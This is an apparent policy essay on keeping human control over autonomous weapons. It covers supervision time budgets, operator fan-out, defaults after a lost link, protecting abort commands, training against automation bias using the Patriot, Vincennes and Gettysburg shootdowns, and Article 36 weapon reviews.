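Of these design rules, deactivation by exhaustion transfers best to autonomous weapons. A loitering munition could power its warhead's fuze from a small separate battery that lasts only as long as the longest permitted mission. Once the battery ran out, the warhead would be inoperable whether or not any software worked, and an engineer with access to the munition could check the wiring. The M85 also shows that a back-up must not depend on the mechanism it backs up. If the abort function runs on the same computer as the targeting software, one crash can disable both.

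The Hague rule's starting point is also useful because a munition's timer could begin when it loses its radio link. The rule shows that states can agree on a number when the class of weapon is narrow enough. One hour made sense for a drifting contact mine, but states would have to review any such figure as technology changes, so that new weapons do not fall outside the rule as influence mines did.

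Target recognition has no good precedent in these treaties. Drafters could specify the number and weight of submunitions because anyone can count and weigh them. A minimum recognition rate would have the same problem as the gravel test, but worse, because the enemy will look for whatever the testers left out. A software update can also change a weapon that has already passed. The M85 did ten times worse in war than in trials, but that does not mean recognition software would too, because many of the bomblet's failures came from bent and dented metal, and software fails in other ways.

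The study itself may be the hardest thing to reproduce for autonomous weapons. Duds and shell casings stay on the ground, so three researchers and a clearance team could work out a failure rate without help from the army that had fired the shells. If an autonomous munition mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the burnt-out bus is evidence of the error, but nothing at the site shows how many other vehicles the munition examined and passed over. Nobody can calculate an error rate without that number, which, if it exists at all, is in data that the weapon stored or sent back to its user.

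## Supervising the weapon and stopping it in time

A battery-powered mine disarms when its battery runs down, even if nobody is monitoring it. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC treats such mechanisms as a fallback for situations where nobody can supervise the weapon and stop it in time.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) draws on experience with civilian robots to set three conditions for effective supervision. The operator needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working way to do so. The ICRC called supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon "absolute minimum requirements" but "no panacea". Even with all three conditions in place, operators may trust the machine too much or feel that responsibility has passed to it.

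### What each condition demands

The sensor that finds the target may be of little use to a supervisor. For example, the antenna of a radar-hunting munition detects radio emissions but cannot show the flats beside the radar, so the supervisor needs a camera on the munition or a view from another aircraft. Boulanin and colleagues report that manufacturers intend most loitering munitions to be supervised in one of these two ways.

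The supervisor also needs a display that makes this information quick to grasp. Boulanin and colleagues collected advice from research on human-robot interaction. Designers should adapt displays to the operator's surroundings and experience, make the overall situation clear, and free the operator from steering. Displays could also show how accurate each piece of information is likely to be, perhaps by colour. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, go further and ask that operators be told why the machine is about to take a certain action. That is feasible for a munition that has matched a radar frequency, but much harder for a trained image classifier, because a score of 93% for "tank" doesn't explain how the classifier arrived at it.

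A crew sitting beside the weapon, as on a ship, can intervene with a switch. A distant weapon needs a permanent communication link. Video needs far more bandwidth than a short command, so a weak link may still carry an order to abort after the video has been lost. The supervisor could then stop the weapon but would not know when to do so.

Stopping also has to be safe. Civilian robots that could injure people usually have what the ICRC calls a "big red button" to stop them, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. If a supervisor cuts the engine of a munition over a town, the warhead falls on the town. An abort command for a flying weapon should therefore disarm the warhead and send the aircraft somewhere harmless, and designers have to choose that place in advance.

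### A time budget

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 20 seconds. The breakdown below uses illustrative figures for each step to calculate the time left for a person.

| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks the object and software classifies it | 4 | 16 |
| Data reach the operator and the command travels back | 1 | 15 |
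| Gun aims and fires, and the shells reach the missile | 3 | 12 |
| Margin for destroying the missile at least 900 metres away | 3 | 9 |

The operator has nine seconds to notice the alert, understand it and act. Someone who already knows which aircraft are nearby might recognise a friendly one in that time, but nobody could investigate an unfamiliar object. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems.

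The operator would have less than nine seconds under other conditions. If the radar detects the missile at 3 kilometres, it will arrive in 10 seconds, but the steps in the table take 11, so the operator has no time. If the missile instead flies at 600 metres per second, the final margin shrinks to 1.5 seconds and the operator has half a second. If four missiles arrive together at the original speed, the operator has little more than two seconds for each.

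When time is this short, the outcome depends largely on what the system does by default if the operator hesitates. A gun that needs approval to fire may not shoot in time to save the ship, while one that fires unless someone vetoes the shot may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

The supervisor of a munition that searches for parked radars is under much less time pressure. At 50 metres per second, a dive from 1.5 kilometres away takes 30 seconds. If the munition needs five seconds to pull out, an abort command can still work for the first 25. The munition could also circle before diving while it alerts its supervisor and waits. The ICRC suggested such a safeguard in 2019, with an alert before every attack and enough time for a person to intervene or authorise it. Waiting uses fuel, exposes the munition to enemy fire and gives the radar crew a chance to switch off, but these drawbacks are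 much less serious than losing a ship. So although lack of time is a strong argument for letting a weapon fire at missiles without approval, it is a weak one for letting it attack radars or tanks that way.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

Armed forces want one person to supervise many weapons. Researchers who study human-robot interaction call the number of machines one person can manage "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based an estimate on how long a robot performs acceptably without attention and how much effort it takes to instruct it again. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write the formula as:

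FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended, and IT is how long each intervention takes. While one machine runs by itself, the operator can attend to NT / IT others, which makes NT / IT + 1 machines in total. If a munition searches for ten minutes before it raises an alert, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to judge the alert, the formula gives 600 / 20 + 1, or 31 munitions.

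An army that relied on this figure of 31 munitions per supervisor would lose control of many of its attacks. The supervisor would be busy every second, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit alone would lower the number to 21.

The formula also works only if the alerts come one at a time. Suppose each munition attacks 30 seconds after its alert unless the supervisor vetoes the strike. If two alerts arrive together, the supervisor finishes judging the first after 20 seconds and has 10 seconds left for the second, half the time needed. Even with only ten munitions whose alerts arrive at random, about 14% of alerts would come less than ten seconds after another and get too little time. In a planned assault, all ten munitions may reach the target area together, and the supervisor could then properly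 judge only one of the ten alerts.

Neglect time is hard to define for a weapon. Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's performance by measures such as its speed towards a goal, and warned that a robot can make fast progress into a dead end. A munition closing quickly on a school bus would score well by that standard. For a weapon, neglect time should end when the user's legal judgement becomes doubtful, which happens sooner in busy surroundings. If a munition needs attention every minute over a town, the formula gives 60 / 20 + 1, or four munitions, without allowing for alerts that coincide. The dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) also concludes that older fan-out models are too optimistic, partly because neglect time mixes what the robot can do with how its operator behaves.

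Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting reduces the estimate. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. In the most automated of four designs, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The researchers added the time that drones spent waiting for attention (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

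This lowered the estimated number of drones by 36 to 67%, depending on the design, with the smallest reduction in the version with the veto. Queues caused an average delay of 35 seconds. The delay was much longer, 264 seconds on average, when an idle operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Some participants forgot to fire at a target, and some let a drone fly into a danger zone.

Only three people used each design, and none had operated drones on real missions, so the percentages are rough. The experiment is better evidence that this type of failure happens than of how often it happens. Supervisors can use a veto only if they notice that there is something to veto, so a longer veto window would not help if they are looking elsewhere.

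More help from the computer did not always improve operators' performance. One design highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and under high workload they did significantly worse than people who had only the veto. Boulanin and colleagues report that people stay more alert when searching for something specific than when only monitoring. A designer could therefore ask the supervisor to mark the target and any nearby buildings on the image, instead of showing a countdown. This would bring the supervisor close to approving each strike, and Boulanin and colleagues suggest keeping targeting under direct remote control wherever there is time for it.

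Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, started from safety and asked how many people a group of machines needs. Their formula is one person for each vehicle and one for each payload, plus one safety officer. A single drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. The fan-out formula would assign all ten to one person, who would still have time to spare. Murphy and Burke's ratio would make large swarms pointless for most armies, and it may be too strict for simple munitions. But the two formulas differ so much that a duty to supervise means little unless it also limits how many weapons each person supervises. The control measures in the GGE's December 2025 draft contain no such limit.

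### When the link fails

Olsen and Goodrich compare a delay in communication to neglect, since in both cases the robot has to function without its operator. The same is true of a weapon while its communications are jammed, so its designers have to choose beforehand what it will do.

| Default after losing the link | Military advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to search and attack | Jamming does not stop the weapon | Nobody can cancel a mistaken attack |
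| Finish only an attack that a person has approved | Jamming around a target does not save it | The approval becomes outdated during a long flight |
| Return, or circle outside the area | The user may regain the link or recover the weapon | An enemy can protect targets by jamming, and the weapon may get lost |
| Deactivate | The weapon cannot be turned against its user | An enemy can defeat it by jamming, and it may fall on people |

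The military argument for autonomy is strongest when the enemy can jam the weapon's link. If every weapon turns back when it loses its link, an enemy with a powerful transmitter can protect a whole stretch of front. The enemy is also most likely to jam around the targets that matter most. A weapon that can finish its mission without a link makes the jammer much less useful.

This benefit is easiest to justify when the weapon flies on to a target that a person has designated, as Ukraine said some of its drones did in June 2025, and much harder to justify when the weapon keeps looking for new targets. If a jammer blocks signals within 2 kilometres of a radar, a munition flying towards the radar at 50 metres per second would be out of contact for the last 40 seconds, and an approval given just before that would still be fairly recent. If the jamming extended for 50 kilometres, the flight would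 take almost 17 minutes, long enough for a column of refugees to reach the target. A rule could let a weapon continue an approved attack for a minute or two after losing its link, then require it to turn away. This would preserve most of the military benefit against short-range jammers but little of it against long-range ones.

Armies facing widespread jamming would object to that result, but the ICRC argues that they may have a duty to use a different weapon if one would let a person intervene. Radio jamming does not always prevent supervision, because a drone can receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, though the cable limits its range. If no weapon that allows intervention is suitable, the commander has to rely on the limits set before launch.

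Turning back can also be dangerous. A munition that has lost both its link and satellite navigation may be unable to navigate back, and one that does return brings a live warhead to its own troops. A weapon could instead circle over open ground, try to restore contact for a set time, and disarm itself if it fails.

### Attacks on the abort command

An enemy who could forge an abort command could turn away every incoming munition. Designers can prevent simple forgeries by having the weapon accept only commands that carry a cryptographic code. An enemy might still record a genuine abort command and transmit it again the next day, so each command also needs a number or time that the weapon will accept only once. If all munitions share one secret key, an enemy who recovers a dud might extract the key and use it to forge commands to the others. Giving each munition its own key would limit the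 damage.

None of this helps against jamming, because an enemy can drown out a command without understanding it. A veto is especially vulnerable. If a weapon attacks unless it receives a "stop" command, jamming removes human control without stopping the attack. An enemy might even want the attack to go ahead, for example if the weapon is diving on a decoy beside a hospital and the enemy hopes to blame the attacker for the deaths. A weapon can instead be designed to attack only while it receives a signal permitting it to, so that jamming stops the strike, which is safer for civilians but also gives the enemy a better defence.

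Designers also have to decide how much proof the weapon should require before it accepts a command. Since obeying a false abort wastes a munition but rejecting a genuine one may kill people, it would make sense to accept an abort over several channels and from several authorised people, and to require stronger proof for any command that adds a target or enlarges the search area. An army that fears losing a whole salvo to one forged message may instead require the stronger proof for aborts, and outsiders would struggle to find out which rule it had chosen.

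### Different levels of control for different weapons

A ship's gun and a loitering munition leave people very different amounts of time to intervene, so a single rule on supervision will suit one of them badly. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini wrote a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. They argue that human control should act as a fail-safe against unlawful harm, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They adapted a five-level scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

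| Level | Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| L3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve | Targets known in advance, or structured settings where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Defence of sites or vehicles with people in them |
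| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never |

States would have to agree on every exception to the default. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so Amoroso and Tamburrini treat them as strong reasons for staying at L1 or L2.

Only weapons at L4 and L5 are autonomous under the definition used here, because at the other levels a person acts before each attack. The proposal would therefore ban most autonomous weapons, with an exception for defensive ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini name three they would allow at L4: the Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and Germany's MANTIS air-defence system. These weapons fire at incoming objects to protect people, and their crews can override them.

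The time budget is a problem for this exception, because an operator with nine seconds can override a particular shot but one with half a second cannot. In a heavy attack, L4 differs from L5 mainly in that the crew can switch off the whole system. The exception is still defensible, because the gun's narrow target profile and known location limit what it can attack even when the crew is too slow to intervene. But those limits then provide most of the control, and a treaty that required only that the crew be able to override the gun would not include them.

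Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that uniform standards for human control are either too loose or too strict. Their example of a loose standard is the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. That may be enough for a known target, but it leaves a weapon unrestrained when it searches for new targets among civilians. A strict standard, such as human approval for every strike, would rule out the ship's gun.

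Applying one list of measures to every autonomous weapon, as the ICRC prefers, avoids arguments about which category a weapon belongs to. Such arguments would be frequent under the differentiated approach, because the same battery can defend a base one day and cover an advancing column the next. According to Boulanin and colleagues, supervisors of existing air-defence systems can already exert more or less control as circumstances require. Because the crew can change the level of control, a rule would have to cover the mode in use as well as the weapon model.

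The two approaches agree about the ship's gun but not about the radar-hunting munition. The ICRC would permit it within limits, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose each radar. Their rule is more convincing when the munition circles for hours over inhabited land. It is less convincing for a sensor-fuzed shell that scans a small patch of ground for four seconds. That shell would also fall under L5, even though the gunner has chosen the place and almost the exact moment of the strike.

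Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would close a gap in the ICRC's approach. A state that invents a new kind of weapon could claim that the weapon meets the ICRC's limits and start using it, whereas under their rule a person would have to choose its targets until other states agreed to an exception. But in a body that works by consensus, any state could block that agreement. Navies that depend on automatic guns would be unlikely to accept this default unless the treaty already contained an exception for defensive systems.

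## Training commanders and operators

A crew with nine seconds to veto a shot can use that time only if someone notices a problem. Whether anyone does depends partly on training and on what the commander learned before activating the weapon. The GGE's December 2025 draft recommended training and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. A recommendation to train people is of little use without a standard that trainees can fail.

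### What each person has to know

In *Command Responsibility*, Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues from existing military duties that commanders must be able to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations and explain them to their forces. They must also be able to limit at least the time and space in which it operates, and to investigate why it did something unexpected.

Before launching radar-hunting munitions, a commander should be able to say what else in the area transmits on the same frequencies, what the munition will do if it loses its link or can no longer determine its position, and who is likely to be near the radars at that time. A commander who cannot answer these questions has no basis for judging whether the attack is lawful.

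Operators need similar knowledge but have to apply it within seconds. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied incidents in which four types shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They concluded that operators need to understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, and what is happening around them. Operators must also be able to question the system's output and abort an attack.

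Commanders and operators need training in judgement as well as on the equipment. Equipment training teaches them what the symbols mean and which buttons to press in which order, and an instructor can test it by timing them. Training in judgement teaches them when a symbol is likely to be wrong. An operator can become very fast at firing on a missile symbol without ever having practised on a false one.

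### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely.

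When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, but this guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, though Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put its success rate against Scuds below 9%. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned in 1992 that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble.

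On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen in the jet.

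The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, and the descending jet met them.

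The board also criticised the training, which had taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The crew had practised recognising generic threats but had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

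After that incident, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready was enough to start an engagement. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

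The military's public summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gave a different account. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also reported a missile. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched. The summary did not explain how operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators also found violations of standard launch procedures.

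The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, and they suggest different remedies. If Hawley is right, the officer needed to know what the order would do in the mode then in use. If the summary is right, crews needed to learn that two batteries of the same type can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence. In either case, the crews had very little time to recover. According to Bode and Watts, operators have a few seconds to veto an automatic Patriot engagement.

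According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. Patriot also wrongly shot down two coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties that month, so the rate was only about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, but two of Patriot's eleven engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Crews had been told to trust a system designed for heavy missile attacks, in a war where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

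The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Hawley reports that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications using cases like those of 2003. It did not lengthen training substantially, and crews still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. In later tests of software upgrades, similar mistakes still occurred, particularly when events did not follow the script.

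### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake when they shot down an airliner even though their system's data were correct. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. The Vincennes shot it down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

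The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how the crew came to mistake the airliner for an F-14 fighter. An operator reported an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not transmitting that code, but the operator's equipment was still pointed at the airfield and may have picked up another aircraft. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the command centre questioned the F-14 label. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings.

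The officer tracking the aircraft reported that it was losing altitude, as an attacker might, when it was actually climbing. Three others agreed that it was descending, though perhaps not independently. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and he gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

Bode and Watts offer a possible explanation for the altitude error. The ship's Aegis combat system had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a descending aircraft. Another American ship, USS Sides, had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. The comparison is imperfect because the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes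 during a gun battle.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that his team recommended better training and displays. The newspaper's *Iran Air Incident* noted that a General Accounting Office report also criticised the provision of stress training for Aegis operators. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found no culpable conduct on board and doubted that the altitude report alone had been decisive. He nevertheless wanted a senior member of the air-defence team to confirm any report that changed the assessment of the situation just as the captain was about to fire.

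The problem recurred in December 2024, when another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy fighters over the Red Sea within about a minute. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the command-centre team could not help restore it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes some of the causes as systemic.

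Better training would not have solved every problem in these cases. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contributed to both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns. It also covers the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. If crews are trained to work around a bad display, armed forces may use that training as an excuse to keep it. Bode and Watts chose incidents that ended in disaster, so their study cannot show how often crews catch an error in time.

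### Experiments on misplaced trust

Laboratory studies can supply some of what accident reports leave out, because researchers know how many errors they planted. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while software monitored the engine gauges for faults. The volunteers missed many more of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Their performance did not deteriorate in this way when monitoring the engine was their only task.

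*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) describes a survey experiment on how background knowledge of AI affects reliance on its advice, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected the results.

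If training works the same way, a short introductory course could make wary recruits overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew, so their results do not show how a course would change any one person. Their participants were also members of the public who were not facing a missile attack.

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, reports the most direct test of training. In it, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare software failures during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than the others before accepting it. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate the risk of following bad advice. The sample was small and the setting civilian, so armed forces would need to repeat the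 test with their own crews.

### From evidence to requirements

These findings support requiring exercises in which the system makes mistakes without the crew knowing when. The mistakes should resemble known failures, such as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, a phantom missile, or two batteries that make the same error. Commanders should also take part, because the F/A-18 shootdown began with an order from the battery's higher command.

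Testing an operator with one planted error a year would prove very little, because someone who catches only half of all system errors would pass half the time. To be 95% confident that an operator catches at least nine errors in ten, examiners would need to see them catch 29 in a row, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is about 0.05. Running that many tests is feasible over several simulator sessions but hardly practical in live exercises.

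Examiners also have to count the real threats that a trainee refuses to engage, since otherwise a trainee could pass by vetoing every engagement. Suppose the crews of 2003 had stopped 80% of wrongful engagements but also 10% of correct ones. On average, they would have saved 1.6 of the two aircraft and let through 0.9 of the nine missiles. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on where the missiles would have landed, so a single pass mark for every weapon would make little sense.

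Operators should requalify whenever a software update changes how the system classifies objects, what it displays or what it does by default. Their sense of when to distrust the system comes from experience with the old version. Minor repairs should not require full recertification, because that would give units a reason to delay useful fixes.

A specific limit on shift length is harder to justify. None of these experiments establishes a maximum number of hours, and a decline after 20 minutes in a laboratory does not mean that a crew is useless after 20 minutes on watch. States could set a provisional limit and test crews at both the beginning and the end of a shift. The 1993 results also suggest that the person who watches for system errors should have no other job, though this is difficult to arrange on a crowded ship.

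The Patriot cases suggest several written conditions under which a unit should refuse to use an automatic mode, or leave it:

- The crew has no working link to anyone who knows where friendly and civilian aircraft are.
- Identification codes are missing, or the query system has been failing.
- The target profile includes threats that the enemy is not known to have and that friendly or civilian objects resemble.
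- The system has displayed targets that nobody can explain.
- Nobody on shift has qualified on the installed software.

Two of these conditions would have applied to the battery that shot down the Tornado, because it lacked one set of identification codes and was using a target profile much broader than the known Iraqi threat. The condition about links would not have applied, because the battery could still reach its headquarters by radio relay. Shutting the battery down would have left ground troops without protection from ballistic missiles, so the rule would have to treat the battery's functions separately. It could have kept defending the troops while needing outside confirmation before firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile, though this would have put the battery at greater risk. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force imposed a much broader restriction, barring Patriot units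 from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval.

Written conditions are most useful when a crew cannot ask anyone. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. According to Iranian accounts cited by Bode and Watts, the crew had been warned of incoming cruise missiles, could not reach its superiors for approval, and had about ten seconds to decide. If the crew had followed a rule to hold fire when contact fails, it would not have shot down the airliner. In another case, the same rule might let a cruise missile through, so a government should decide beforehand which risk to accept.

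### Whether anyone can stay alert

Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" and doubts that training can achieve it. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The problem gets worse when the system performs well, because a crew that has repeatedly seen it be right has little reason to check it again. Simulators are of limited help because instructors find it hard to reproduce the extreme situations in which intervention matters.

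This is a serious objection to counting a person at a screen as a safeguard, but it only partly explains the shootdowns. According to Bode and Watts, an Army review named poor vigilance as a key factor in the Patriot cases. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had noticed the track, queried it and had a minute to think. They lacked a reason to doubt the symbol, and training could have given them one. The Vincennes crew had far too much to do, so boredom does not explain that shootdown either.

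Armed forces can also reduce the vigilance they require of operators. They can reserve automatic mode for periods when they expect an attack, rotate the people who watch for errors, and give operators active work such as comparing each new track with flight schedules. Planting errors during routine duty would make real errors feel less rare to operators. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags. Doing it on a live weapon would be dangerous, because a crew might fire at a planted target or dismiss a real one as a test. Planted errors should instead be used on a simulator or a disconnected console.

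Hawley would keep automatic modes, which may be the only defence against a large salvo of missiles. He cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks as organisations that stay wary for years through experienced staff and a culture that rewards people for reporting small errors. Such a culture takes far longer to build than a training course. Bode and Watts likewise consider stringent training necessary but "not a panacea".

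Training works best as a backup to limits on how the weapon is used. If exercises show that a unit's supervisors miss a third of the system's errors, its commander should set a target profile, area and duration that would be acceptable even if nobody intervened. Without such results, the commander can only guess how much protection the supervisors provide.

### A commander who answers for the decision

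Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Miller stresses that commanders must look for reasonably available information and may not simply accept assurances they should have known were unreliable. For an autonomous weapon, such assurances would include a manufacturer's claim about its accuracy.

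The doctrine is hard to apply to weapon errors because a weapon cannot commit a crime. If software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and every soldier involved acted reasonably, there may be no crime for which the commander could be liable. Miller responds that commanders still have duties to train their forces and to investigate, and can be held accountable for neglecting them.

The old cases show how easily an accident can end with no one held responsible. Investigators found no negligence by the Tornado crew and no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, according to Hawley, who thought it undeserved. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Each decision may have been fair to the person concerned, but other people had written the broad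 target profile, shortened the courses and told crews to trust the system.

Naming one responsible commander for each activation would help only if that person had authority over the weapon's mode and limits. Before activation, the commander could sign a short form that states the target profile, the mode, the known failure conditions, the expected civilian presence and the circumstances in which the unit must stop. Whoever certified the crew and approved its training should also sign. That would make it harder to blame an inexperienced officer for decisions that senior officers had made years earlier. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was reportedly a lieutenant fresh out of training.

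## Testing and legal review before a weapon is fielded

A commander can list a weapon's known failure conditions only if testers looked for them before the weapon entered service. Military lawyers use the test results to decide whether using the weapon would be lawful. If an armed force skips either step, its commanders have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

### What a legal review has to decide

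Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol. It covers buyers as well as makers, so a country that imports a loitering munition cannot rely on the seller's review alone.

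Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. They check whether a treaty bans it outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. They do not have to foresee every misuse, because even a lawful weapon such as a rifle can be used to shoot civilians.

The protocol leaves the review procedure to each state, and no international body checks that reviews take place. Estimates of how many states have a standing procedure are usually around 20. Membership of the protocol does not reliably show whether a state has one. The United States has not joined, but it has reviewed new weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine said at the GGE's final session that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while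 some members have none.

States rarely publish the results of these reviews, and the protocol does not oblige them to. A review of a radar-hunting munition would describe its frequencies, range and weaknesses, all of which an enemy could use, and manufacturers want to keep their software secret. The GGE's December 2025 draft encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial restrictions. A state could do this by describing its review committee in detail without revealing what the committee had decided about any weapon.

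At a March 2026 briefing listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, SIPRI described procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. If lawyers first see a munition after the contract is signed, a condition they set, such as a separate channel for abort commands, may require an unbudgeted redesign.

### What autonomy adds to the review

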